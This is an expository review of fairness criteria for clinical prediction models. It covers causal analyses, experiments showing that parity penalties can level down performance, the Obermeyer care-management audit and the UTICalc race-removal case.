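Even with correct labels and nobody missing from the data, equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness. In their 2025 analysis, Pfohl and colleagues consider a model that makes the best possible predictions from the available information, so small samples and poor programming cannot explain a performance gap between groups. They then draw a causal diagram for each way the groups might differ.

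In "covariate shift", the recorded characteristics differ between groups but lead to illness in the same way, as when one group is older. In "outcome shift", people with the same recorded characteristics have different risks in different groups because of something unrecorded, such as polluted air. The other two diagrams apply when the illness causes the recorded characteristics, as with symptoms. In "label shift", the illness is more common in one group but looks the same in both. In "presentation shift", it is equally common in both groups but looks different in each.

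| | Equally frequent outcomes at each predicted risk: model ignores group | Same: model uses group | Equalised odds at every threshold: model ignores group | Same: model uses group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | yes | yes | no | no |
| Outcome shift | no | yes | no | no |
| Label shift | no | yes | yes | no |
| Presentation shift | no | yes | no | no |

"Yes" means that the best possible model is certain to meet the criterion. It is certain to meet equalised odds only when the illness looks the same in both groups and the model ignores group membership. The best predictions don't guarantee equal overall performance in any of the four settings, because social disadvantage gives some groups a different distribution of risk, which leads to the infra-marginality that Corbett-Davies and Goel described. A gap may therefore appear even in a model that serves every group as well as the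 data allow.

Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled comparison to find out what lies behind a gap. Suppose a model is right for 95 per cent of young patients and 80 per cent of old ones, whatever their group. If group 1 is 80 per cent young and group 2 is 20 per cent young, the model is right for 92 per cent of group 1 and 83 per cent of group 2. The auditor can weight the whole population so that it has the same ages as group 2, and calculate performance again. If the result is also 83 per cent, age explains the gap. In general, the auditor chooses a control variable V, weights each person in proportion to P(A = a | V), and calculates

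Tₐ = (performance in group a) − (weighted performance in the whole population)

If Tₐ differs from zero by more than chance would explain, predictions and outcomes still depend on group membership after the auditor accounts for V. The comparison is therefore a conditional independence test. When V is the predicted risk, it tests whether patients with the same predicted risk have the outcome equally often in every group. When V is the patients' characteristics and the model ignores group, it tests whether group membership adds information about the outcome beyond those characteristics.

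The method gave the expected results in simulations. Pfohl and colleagues also applied it to Californian census data, where they predicted income and enrolment in public health insurance. Recorded characteristics explained much of the difference in performance for income but not for insurance, where adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. The census data let them test the method on real people but not on clinical decisions.

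The method has a serious weakness, which they acknowledge. A very poor model can also produce a Tₐ of zero, so the test cannot by itself distinguish an unavoidable gap from bad modelling. Explaining a gap also does not justify it. If group 2's records lack test results because its clinics are underfunded, controlling for missing results would hide the gap in the audit without reducing it in the clinics. Their analysis also assumes unbiased labels and a policy under which accurate prediction serves fairness, and they warn against taking either for granted.

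### Causal definitions of fairness

Coston and colleagues ask what would happen to people without an intervention, but some of those at high risk would not benefit from it. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, use both potential outcomes. For a drug that prevents heart attacks, R = (Y¹, Y⁰) sorts patients into four types: those who stay well either way, those whom the drug saves, those who have a heart attack either way, and those whose heart attack the drug causes. With D = 1 for a decision to treat, principal fairness requires that

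P(D = 1 | R = r, A = a) is the same for every group a and every type r.

Thus women whom the drug would save must be as likely to get it as men whom it would save. Imai and Jiang's example concerns judges who detain or release people after arrest. In both groups, the judge detains 80 per cent of those who would commit a crime whether detained or released, 20 per cent of those who would commit none either way, and half of each of the other two types. The decisions therefore satisfy principal fairness. But among people who did commit a new crime, the judge had detained 60 per cent in group A and 50 per cent in group B, because the groups contain different mixtures of the four types. The decisions also fail Coston and colleagues' criterion, because among people who would commit a crime if released, the judge detains 66 per cent in one group and 62 per cent in the other.

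Principal fairness comes closer to equal benefit than ordinary equalised odds, but it is still a parity criterion, so a hospital that withheld the drug from everyone would satisfy it. Principal fairness is also harder to check, because nobody can observe which type a patient is. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) shows how a randomised experiment that gives judges a risk score for only some decisions can help to estimate whether the score makes decisions fairer within each type.

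Counterfactual fairness depends instead on what would have happened if the patient had belonged to another group. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, the 2019 paper that defended equalised odds, combined the two ideas. It required the same prediction for a patient and that patient's hypothetical counterpart in another group if both would have the same outcome. These counterparts do not exist, so Pfohl, Duan and colleagues used a neural network to generate them from hospital records. They acknowledged that the criterion rests on untestable assumptions and that they could not guarantee that the data determined the right answer.

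Some critics doubt that anyone could change a patient's race and nothing else. They can appeal to a slogan in statistics, "no causation without manipulation", which means that we can speak of a cause's effect only if we can imagine changing the cause. Coston and colleagues add the practical objection that if a girl is likely to fail because her parents and teachers neglected her education on account of her sex, treating her as if she had always been a boy could deny her the tutor she now needs.

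These objections do not apply to most of the causal work described here. Coston, Imai and Jiang, and Liu and their co-authors consider changes to a decision, not to a person's race. In Pfohl and colleagues' 2025 diagrams, group and health are associated because of unrecorded conditions, and group membership is not a direct cause of a patient's characteristics or outcome. A hospital can investigate such conditions and change some of them, such as how often a clinic tests its patients.

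### Assumptions that the data cannot test

The more general objection is that causal analysis replaces a visible statistic with assumptions that outsiders cannot check. To estimate untreated risk, Coston and colleagues must assume that their data include everything that influenced both the decision to intervene and the outcome, which no one can confirm from the records. Bakalar and colleagues note that methods for removing label bias are very sensitive to the causal model, which researchers mostly cannot verify.

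A causal model could therefore also provide a veneer of neutrality. In the missing-diagnosis example, group 2's records show 100 cases among 1,000 people, just as they would if only 100 people in the group were ill. A hospital could draw a causal diagram in which group 2 is healthier, and report with technical authority that its model treats both groups alike. Few patients or managers would be able to challenge that report. This is a good reason to distrust causal claims of fairness, but it does not justify the simpler test, which depends on the same assumption but leaves it implicit.

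One response is to calculate how much the conclusion depends on the assumption. The formula above gives a true sensitivity of 74 per cent if doctors diagnosed 90 per cent of the ill patients in group 2, and 62 per cent if they diagnosed 70 per cent. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) extends this sensitivity analysis to several forms of bias, including proxy labels and selection. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) models how the labels were produced. This method improves predictions when researchers already know a lot about that process. When they know little, it shows how much the predictions depend on guesses.

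New data can sometimes settle the matter. The hospital could test 200 randomly chosen undiagnosed patients in each group. If the table is right, the tests would find about 22 ill people in group 2 and none in group 1.

Goodman and colleagues recommend measuring effects on health with randomised trials, which can show whether an intervention works even when nobody understands why. They would require some benefit for every identifiable group, so that gains for one group could not offset harm to another. Randomisation removes confounding between treatment and outcome, but it does not correct a flawed label, so a trial that counted only diagnosed illness would still miss the patients whom doctors had failed to diagnose.

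## Experiments on health records: what enforcing parity does

Developers can test the harm claim without changing anyone's care. They train one model on old records in the ordinary way and another with a fairness constraint, then compare the two on patients left out of training. The comparison shows how the constraint changes the predictions and, with some assumptions about treatment, the benefit that patients could expect. It cannot show effects on health, because these patients had already received the care their doctors chose.

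### The experiment behind the critique

The "veneer" passage comes at the end of an experiment of this kind. Pfohl and colleagues used three databases and treated each pairing of an outcome with an attribute, such as readmission with sex, as a separate case, for a total of 25 cases.

| Database | Patients | Outcomes | Attributes | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford hospital records | 198,644 | Death in hospital, stay of a week or more, readmission within thirty days | Race and ethnicity, sex, age | 9 |
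| Optum insurance claims | 8,074,571 | Stay of a week or more, readmission within thirty days | Sex, age | 4 |
| MIMIC-III intensive care records | 26,170 | Intensive care for over three days, intensive care for over seven days, death in intensive care, death in hospital | Race and ethnicity, sex, age | 12 |

In each case they trained neural networks to minimise

(prediction error) + λR

R measures how far the predictions depart from parity, and λ sets how much that departure counts in training. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training. The experiments used ten values of λ between 0.001 and 10, and six versions of R. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds each had two versions, one comparing the groups' average predicted risks and the other comparing the whole distributions. Across the 25 cases, this gave 1,500 combinations.

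The ordinary models were less accurate for some groups than for others. Stanford's readmission model had an AUC of 0.78 for Asian patients, 0.77 for Hispanic patients, 0.71 for White patients and 0.66 for Black patients, although its predicted risks were close to calibrated in every group. Penalties for unequal opportunity or unequal odds rarely improved predictions for the group with the lowest AUC. With few exceptions, heavier penalties made predictions worse for every group, including that one, which is the more severe form of levelling down.

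Threshold-free equalised odds requires identical ROC curves, and therefore identical AUCs, which helps to explain the result. If training cannot raise the AUC of 0.66, it can meet the criterion only by lowering the others. A model can also comply by predicting nearly the same risk for everyone, which satisfies every parity criterion but is useless to a doctor. Something like this may have happened when Pfohl and colleagues penalised violations of equal opportunity between age groups in the readmission model. The gap in demographic parity, which they had not targeted, shrank from 0.041 to 0.001, while the AUC fell sharply in every age group.

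Some penalties did not even reduce the disparity they targeted. In the same Stanford readmission task, the heaviest penalty for unequal opportunity between the sexes widened the gap from 0.0056 to 0.0069.

Demographic parity penalties had more varied effects. Some changed performance very little, and a few improved it for one or more groups. In the best-known improvement, the readmission model's AUC for Black patients rose from 0.66 to 0.69, but this result rests on few patients. The Stanford data included 7,813 Black patients, of whom 5.8 per cent were readmitted, and Pfohl and colleagues kept a tenth of all patients for the final test. The improvement therefore depends on how the model ranked about 45 readmitted people, at one of ten penalty weights.

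The losses elsewhere may also have been larger than necessary. Pfohl and colleagues caution that penalties may exaggerate the trade-off, and that methods which build the criterion into training as an explicit constraint might satisfy it with smaller losses. They also kept each network's size and other settings at the values that had worked best for the ordinary model, which gave that model an advantage. And they enforced parity at every threshold, although a hospital that acts at a single threshold needs parity only there.

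Researchers who look only at the gap can miss these harms. The review *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* describes an earlier heart-risk model that Pfohl and others trained on the records of over 250,000 patients. Among patients who later developed heart disease, a fairness method cut the difference between men's and women's predicted risks from 0.0167 to 0.0059. The model became fairer by that measure, but the difference could have shrunk just as much if the predictions had become worse for both sexes.

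### From accuracy to benefit: the case of statins

Whether a lower AUC harms patients depends on the treatment decisions that follow from the predictions. Statins make a good test because American guidelines set explicit thresholds for prescribing them. Under these guidelines, doctors should consider a statin when a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke reaches 7.5 per cent, and a high-intensity statin when it exceeds 20 per cent.

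Retraining the guidelines' risk equations to equalise error rates at both thresholds, 7.5 and 20 per cent, shows how parity can conflict with such advice. In data on 25,619 people from six long-running heart studies, the constraint lowered the AUC only from 0.827 to 0.822. But among people to whom the constrained model gave a risk of 7.5 per cent, the real risk was about 4 per cent, and among those given 20 per cent it was about 44 per cent. A doctor following the guidelines would have offered statins to some people at too little risk to need them and underestimated the danger to others. At the lower threshold, recalibrating the ordinary model separately for each group brought the predicted risks closer to the real ones but widened the gaps in false negative rates. Recalibration did not help at 20 per cent, probably because few patients had risks that high.

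In 2022, Pfohl and colleagues extended the analysis to net benefit. They used insurance records of people aged 40 to 75 with no history of heart disease or statin use, and assumed that a statin lowers anyone's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke by 27.5 per cent. Treating a hundred people whose risk is 7.5 per cent would prevent about two of these events. A doctor who starts treatment at that risk in effect judges the side effects and inconvenience for a hundred people to be as bad as two events, and one who waits until the risk is 20 per cent judges them to be as bad as 5.5.

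The first experiments tested methods meant to help poorly served groups. Some penalised differences in accuracy, while others trained the model to do as well as possible for whichever group it currently served worst. The second approach resembles the maximin goal, so it should avoid deliberate levelling down. Neither approach gave any group a higher AUC than ordinary training on everyone's data, and most of the models did substantially worse. Training a separate model for each group usually did not help either, probably because smaller groups then had too little data.

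Some of these methods improved calibration, which produced small gains in net benefit for some groups. But none of the alternatives gave any group more net benefit than the simpler approach of keeping the ordinary model and adjusting the threshold to correct for miscalibration.

Pfohl and colleagues then penalised violations of equalised odds, varying the strength of the penalty. In the unpenalised model, Black patients had the highest true and false positive rates and Asian patients the lowest, in line with how common heart disease was in each group. A heavy penalty nearly eliminated these differences by pulling everyone's predicted risk towards the average, so the model overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones. Net benefit fell clearly in every racial and ethnic group at both treatment thresholds.

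Light penalties, by contrast, happened to correct the ordinary model, which had overestimated risk somewhat. Net benefit hardly changed at the 7.5 per cent threshold and may have risen slightly at 20 per cent. Enforcing parity can therefore be harmless or mildly helpful, but the help here came from better calibration, which a hospital could have obtained without a parity penalty.

When Pfohl and colleagues moved each group's threshold to correct for the heavily penalised models' distorted risks, most of the lost benefit returned. But the error rates then differed between groups at least as much as they had under the ordinary model, so recovering most of the benefit meant giving up parity.

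This is stronger evidence for the harm claim than the earlier fall in AUC, because it accounts for what doctors do with a prediction. It still assumes unbiased labels, unlimited capacity and a statin effect that is the same for everyone, all of which favour ordinary training.

The preferred alternative, adjusting the thresholds, also involves comparing groups, because the hospital has to check calibration in each one. Calibration within groups is itself a fairness criterion. Forcing error rates to match failed in this experiment, but looking for groups for which the model performed badly remained useful.

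### Parity in X-rays and other data

Researchers have also tested group fairness methods on chest X-rays. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recount in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* that models can infer a patient's demographic group from a chest X-ray. Leaving race out of the inputs therefore does not stop a model from using it. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) compared nine methods for making such models fairer on two large X-ray collections. The methods that achieved group fairness did so by making performance worse for all groups. This agrees with the results from hospital records, but Stephen Pfohl worked on all of these studies, so they are less independent than their number suggests.

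Levelling down also occurs outside medicine. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, a 2024 review, notes that popular fairness methods have produced it in general image recognition and in language tasks. The review recommends that researchers report performance for both advantaged and disadvantaged groups, because neither the gap between groups nor the worst group's score shows whether performance has fallen for another group. Many researchers do not check for side effects. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 74 papers from several areas of AI that measured an extra requirement such as fairness or robustness. In 62 of them, researchers tried to improve that measure, but only 48 examined how this affected other measures. Only one paper, by Pfohl and others, gave concrete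 advice on using such a measure to build a better system overall.

The strongest evidence that levelling down is avoidable comes from data in rows and columns, the format of most health records. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) tested eight fairness methods on such data, though not specifically in medicine. All eight tended to raise the disadvantaged group's selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate and to lower the same rates in the advantaged group, which is a transfer between groups rather than levelling down. The disadvantaged group's true positive rate rose substantially in 22 to 88 per cent of tasks, depending on the method.

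This study and the Stanford experiment used the same kind of data but measured different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. A method can raise all three rates in a group by lowering that group's threshold, without making the model better at distinguishing ill people from healthy ones. A higher selection rate benefits people who want a loan, but it can harm patients who may get a drug with side effects, as it did group 2 in the earlier decision-theory example. The transfer is therefore most relevant to rationed care.

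Changing thresholds is also the most direct way to obtain parity. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, a paper on opioid addiction treatment, describes a standard tool that searches for a threshold for each group without changing the trained model. If no set of thresholds gives exact parity, the tool can randomize between thresholds, so two patients from the same group with the same predicted risk may get different decisions.

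In *KAISEN* (2026), Roy, Girmachew and Chavan compared two adjustments in 48 runs on synthetic patients. Using separate thresholds for each group narrowed the gap in error rates in every run, by 28.5 percentage points on average. Recalibrating each group made risk estimates more accurate but narrowed the gap in only 19 runs. Because the patients were synthetic, the results don't show how large such gaps are in hospitals, but they fit the results for the heart-risk equations and the conflict between calibration and equal error rates described earlier.

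Newer methods try to help the worst-served group with less loss of performance, and their results are mixed. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) directs the penalty at the groups with the largest differences in error rates, and reports smaller disparities with diagnostic performance preserved. If the finding holds up elsewhere, it would suggest that parity penalties need not make a model worse. But a model can preserve its performance without improving it for the patients it served worst.

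Another approach intervenes before diagnosis, when software turns a scanner's signals into a picture. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) applied an equalised odds constraint at this stage. The typical disparity between the sexes fell by 16.5 per cent, but image quality and diagnostic performance also declined modestly. The gains varied by disease and attribute.

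A third experiment found no such gain. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compared six strategies for fifteen X-ray findings, including methods that edit signs of age or sex out of the image. The strategies did not differ significantly in how much the AUC varied between groups. They did differ in how well they performed for the worst-off group, where one of the image-editing methods came last and training on unedited images was among the best options.

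### Narrowing a gap without enforcing parity

If the aim is health equity, the gap in health matters more than the gap in error rates. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues measured the gap in health directly in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, using data on 477,558 people from UK Biobank, a large British research database. They built a model of the risk of developing type 2 diabetes within five years, without constraining it to satisfy parity, and assumed that doctors would refer anyone with a risk of 15 per cent or more to a diet and exercise programme.

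The results are subgroup net benefits multiplied by 10,000, so a score of 10,000 would mean that diabetes placed no burden on the group.

| Ethnic group | Nobody referred | Model that includes ethnicity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

Every group gained, and the groups with the most diabetes gained the most. The gap between white and Asian people shrank by 48, to 373 (95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction: 32 to 66), so the model closed only about a ninth of the original gap.

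Leaving ethnicity out of the model reduced the Asian group's gain by 32, more than half, because the model then underestimated Asian people's risk. The diabetes-screening example in *Designing equitable algorithms* supports the same conclusion. In both cases, the worse-off group benefited when the model used information that some people consider unfair to use.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also calculated what would happen if doctors referred a random 5 per cent of people. This policy meets demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds, since everyone has the same chance of referral whatever their group or future health. It narrowed the gap between white and Asian people by 25, but only by harming both groups. Most of the people it selected would never have developed diabetes, and the white group lost more because it had more such people.

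The random-referral result shows that a policy can pass all three parity tests and narrow a health gap while leaving everyone worse off. Nobody would propose referring patients at random, so the result is not evidence of how often real fairness methods level down.

The diabetes figures also depend on the assumption that the programme works equally well for every ethnic group, since Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied the effect from a single prevention study to all of them. If Asian patients found the classes harder to attend, they would gain less than the table suggests. Asian patients made up about 2 per cent of the sample, so their confidence interval is wide.

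### Lung screening with too few scans

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues built a second model for selecting people for lung cancer scans, and compared fifths of the population ranked by deprivation. Scanning everyone whose six-year risk was at least 1.5 per cent gave the most deprived fifth a gain of 5.0 per 10,000 on the same scale. The next fifth gained 2.1, and the others gained less. The gap between the most and least deprived fell from 42 to 38. Scanning people at random narrowed gaps slightly, but again harmed every group.

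The model selected nearly 5 per cent of people, so Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues asked what would happen if the health service could scan only 3 per cent or 1 per cent. The service could either choose the thresholds that gave the greatest total benefit, or lower the threshold for the most deprived fifth and raise it for everyone else.

| Limit on scans | Most that the choice changes for the most deprived fifth | Most that it changes for the population as a whole |
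|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | 4.2 per 10,000 | 0.8 per 10,000 |
| 1 per cent | 2.8 per 10,000 | 0.7 per 10,000 |

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues describe the differences in overall benefit as very small. They are small in absolute terms, but so is the benefit of screening. Even without a limit on scans, the average gain across the five groups was below 2.7 per 10,000, so giving the most deprived fifth the strongest possible priority could reduce the programme's benefit by about 30 per cent or more. Policies between the two extremes would reduce it less. A health service could reasonably accept such a loss to help people in poor areas, but this is a substantial choice about distribution.

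### Taking a model to new patients

All these comparisons test a model on patients from the database that trained it. In *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025) instead applied a Stanford model to the records of 397,150 patients in the US health system for veterans. The model predicts which patients will still be getting opioids three to six months after surgery. They did not enforce parity at either place, so their results bear on the insufficiency claim but not the harm claim.

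At Stanford, the model had an AUC of 0.74 and performed about equally well in every group. Among veterans, its AUC fell to 0.70 and varied by group. It was 0.68 for Hispanic patients, compared with 0.70 for others, and 0.63 for patients who had taken opioids before surgery, compared with 0.68 for those who had not. The gap between Hispanic patients and others is small, but it is statistically significant because there were so many veterans.

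Some of the gaps may have existed at Stanford all along. The test there included only 8,301 patients, too few to reveal small differences in the smaller groups. Roy and colleagues point out more generally that an audit gives the same passing result whether a disparity is absent or the group is too small for the test to detect it. A pass is therefore weakest as evidence of fairness for small minorities, who are often the patients a fairness audit is supposed to protect.

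Clinical usefulness changed more than AUC did. Long-term opioid use was more common among the veterans, at 34 per cent against 15 per cent. For those who had taken opioids before surgery, the model became useful only at decision thresholds of about 50 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent for patients in general. Retraining the model on veterans' records raised the overall AUC to 0.82, but the gap between patients with and without earlier opioid use remained. Naderalvojoud and colleagues suggest training a separate model for each group, which could improve predictions for both without requiring their error rates to match.

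## Audits of tools in use: passing one test and failing patients

Most of the models in these experiments never guided anyone's care. Auditing the tools that hospitals buy is harder because the companies that sell them seldom let outsiders see the data or the outcome label. The best-known exception is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), the audit behind Benjamin's commentary. The team had the scores from a widely used commercial algorithm, its input data and records of what later happened to the patients.

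The algorithm selects patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, US health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3 per cent. It also referred patients above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

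The algorithm calculated each score from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs, but not race. Its outcome label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital treated the score as a measure of need and assumed that the patients with the greatest need would benefit most from the programme.

### Calibrated for cost but not for illness

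The data covered 2013 to 2015 and included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all insured. Obermeyer and colleagues tested the weaker form of calibration by checking whether Black and White patients with the same score went on to have the same average outcome. They did this for two outcomes, cost and the number of active chronic illnesses.

| At the same score | Black patients | White patients |
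|---|---|---|
| Cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the top 5 per cent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic illnesses at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Black patients cost more than White patients with the same score, by 3 per cent at the median score and 4 per cent at the top. Because these differences are small, Obermeyer and colleagues call the predictions well calibrated across races. The algorithm came close to satisfying a group fairness criterion for cost, the label it was built to predict.

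The tool clearly failed the same criterion for illness. Black patients at the cut-off for automatic selection had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than White patients. At any given score they also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia. The difference in long-term blood sugar alone was large enough to imply a 30 per cent difference in death rates.

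The two results are compatible because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so an algorithm that predicted spending accurately underestimated Black patients' need. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis.

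Demographic parity would have been even more misleading. Black patients made up 11.9 per cent of the sample but 17.7 per cent of the top-scoring group, so the algorithm selected them about 1.6 times as often as White patients. An auditor who compared selection rates might have worried that the algorithm was unfair to White patients. Equalising the rates would have cut the Black share of places by a third, even though Black patients already had to be sicker than White patients to get a place.

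The audit may understate the gap, because a count of recorded illnesses misses any that doctors failed to diagnose. Obermeyer and colleagues also measured how much care patients needed rather than how much the programme would help them. If it did little for the sickest patients, selecting more of them would be less valuable than it appears from the figures.

### Changing the label

The paper's abstract estimates that removing the bias would raise the Black share of the top-scoring group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the next pair were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model would have to predict, so a real algorithm would be unlikely to raise the share as much.

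A second experiment better shows what a developer could do. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way, without using race, and changed only the label. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic illnesses | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
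| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could defend any of these models on its accuracy, but the choice of label nearly doubled the Black share.

The manufacturer repeated the audit on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758, without any fairness constraint in training.

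Doctors had done little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. The share would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked patients at random among those with similar scores, and by the paper's own test that difference could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent.

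Other products probably had the same problem, since the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost, but outsiders could not easily check. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, the society, eight leading insurers and two hospitals declined to comment on the findings.

### Fairness and accuracy together

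In US law, an organisation can sometimes defend a policy that burdens one racial group by showing that a legitimate goal requires it. The defence fails if a less discriminatory policy would serve the goal as well. In *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2025) devised a statistical test for whether such an alternative exists and applied it to the care-management algorithm. They used data on 48,784 patients, presumably the synthetic copy that Obermeyer and colleagues released in place of the confidential records.

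They counted an algorithm as more accurate if the Black and White patients it selected both had more chronic illnesses the following year, and as fairer if the numbers for the two groups were closer. They used half the data to train a model to predict illness and the other half to compare it with the existing algorithm, and repeated this with seven random splits. The results below are averages over the splits.

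| Among the 3 per cent selected | Existing algorithm | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Illnesses per Black patient | 6.54 | 7.60 |
| Illnesses per White patient | 5.13 | 7.35 |
| Gap | 1.41 | 0.25 |

The new model was better on all three measures. After allowing for chance, Auerbach and colleagues had evidence that it cut the gap by 64 per cent without reducing accuracy for either group. In the Stanford experiments, by contrast, penalising unequal error rates usually made predictions worse. The care-management algorithm had more room for improvement because it was predicting the wrong outcome.

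If accuracy instead means selecting the patients who will cost most, Auerbach and colleagues could not show that a fairer algorithm would be at least as accurate. They had trained their alternative to predict illness, so a different model might have met that standard. Still, a hospital might be able to defend the old algorithm if it says its programme exists to save money, but not if it says the programme exists to improve health.

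Researchers have since looked for ways to detect a bad label before a tool goes into use. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method called AEquity, which compares groups under each candidate label. In the care-management data, a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the least biased label.

### UTICalc and the removal of race

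Obermeyer and colleagues do not report any earlier fairness test of the care-management algorithm. UTICalc's developers revised the tool because of concerns about racial bias, and researchers later asked whether patients were better off.

UTICalc estimates the probability that a feverish child under two has a urinary tract infection. About 7 per cent of such children in emergency departments have one. A missed infection can scar the kidneys, but getting a clean urine sample quickly means passing a catheter into the bladder, which is uncomfortable and can cause an infection.

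The first version, from 2018, used five facts about the child: age, sex and circumcision status, height of fever, whether the fever had another likely source, and whether the child was Black. It recommended a catheter when the risk of infection was 2 per cent or more. At a risk of 2 per cent, doctors would catheterise 49 uninfected children for each infected one. A second model added the urine results and recommended antibiotics when the risk was 5 per cent or more.

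UTICalc was not unusual in using race. According to *Disparities in Urine Testing Among Febrile Children in US Emergency Departments*, the American Academy of Pediatrics' 2011 guidelines treated White girls and non-Black boys as higher risk. In 2022 UTICalc's developers replaced race with earlier urinary infections and the duration of the fever. HealthDay's *Role of Race in Calculating UTI Risk in Children Reassessed* (2022) reported that the change did not affect accuracy. Clay Smith, summarising the research for JournalFeed, noted that a likely drawback was 18 per cent more testing of Black children, without finding more infections.

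Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, compared the 2018 and 2022 versions of UTICalc on the records of 292 children. One of UTICalc's developers was on the team. The new version was much fairer by the standard of equal opportunity. The gap between Black and nonblack children in the share of infections detected fell from 44 to 14 percentage points. Removing race may not explain all of the improvement, because the new version also had the two extra predictors. The main results report only the gap, so it is unclear from them whether the new version caught more infections in Black children or fewer in the others.

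To estimate what the change meant for patients, Anderson and colleagues built a decision tree. It starts with whether to use a catheter, followed by the urine result and whether to give antibiotics. It then branches on whether the child has an infection and whether the infection resists the drug, which they assumed happens 10 per cent of the time. Each path ends in a utility between 0 and 1, and the recommended decision is the one with the highest expected utility.

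About a quarter of the children would have received different advice under the new version.

| Change in advice | Black children | Nonblack children |
|---|---|---|
| From no catheter to catheter | 27 (24%) | 8 (4%) |
| From catheter to no catheter | 7 (6%) | 35 (19%) |
| No change | 78 (70%) | 137 (76%) |
| Total | 112 | 180 |

After the revision, the tree recommended catheters for 20 more Black children and 27 fewer nonblack children. Average expected utility barely changed, from 0.9504 to 0.9499. The gap in expected utility between the groups fell from 0.0151 to 0.0068, but Anderson and colleagues judged this change not statistically significant. They concluded that the revision had improved fairness in predictions but not in outcomes.

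### Testing the UTICalc conclusion

The gap in expected utility more than halved. If the change was not statistically significant, that does not show there was no improvement, because a study of only 292 children could easily have missed a real one.

The published figures also look inconsistent.

| Reduction in the gap | Estimate | Reported error | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections detected (equal opportunity) | 0.2969 | 0.1485 | below 0.0001 |
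| Expected utility | 0.0083 | 0.0027 | 0.437 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were none. As a rule of thumb, an estimate twice its standard error has a p-value of about 0.05, and an estimate three times its standard error has one of about 0.002. The first p-value in the table therefore looks much too small and the second much too large. Anderson and colleagues calculated them by resampling the data 1,000 times, which is too few to establish a p-value as low as 0.0001.

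The second figure may come from treating the two versions as if they had been tested on different children. Their separate errors would then combine to about 0.0096, giving a p-value near 0.4. The reported error of 0.0027 makes more sense for a comparison on the same children. Resampled estimates need not follow the rule of thumb exactly, so this does not prove a mistake, but both discrepancies favour the paper's conclusion that the two measures diverge. Each resample also contained only 100 children, which would make the errors about 1.7 times as large as those from resamples of all 292.

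Even if the gap in expected utility did shrink, the revision may not have made care fairer. That gap favoured Black children under both versions, whereas the equal opportunity gap presumably went against them, since the 2018 version rated them as lower-risk. Anderson and colleagues also calculated expected utility from each version's own predicted risks, so a model that rates Black children as less likely to be infected will also give them a higher expected utility. Removing race from the model brings the groups' predicted risks closer together, and so their expected utilities, regardless of what actually happens to the children.

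The utilities come from payments: $900 for a basic emergency visit, $1,300 for a visit with a catheter, about $24 for the catheterisation and $4 for antibiotics. They count a missed infection as the cost of a second visit and a course of antibiotics, and leave out the child's pain and any kidney scarring.

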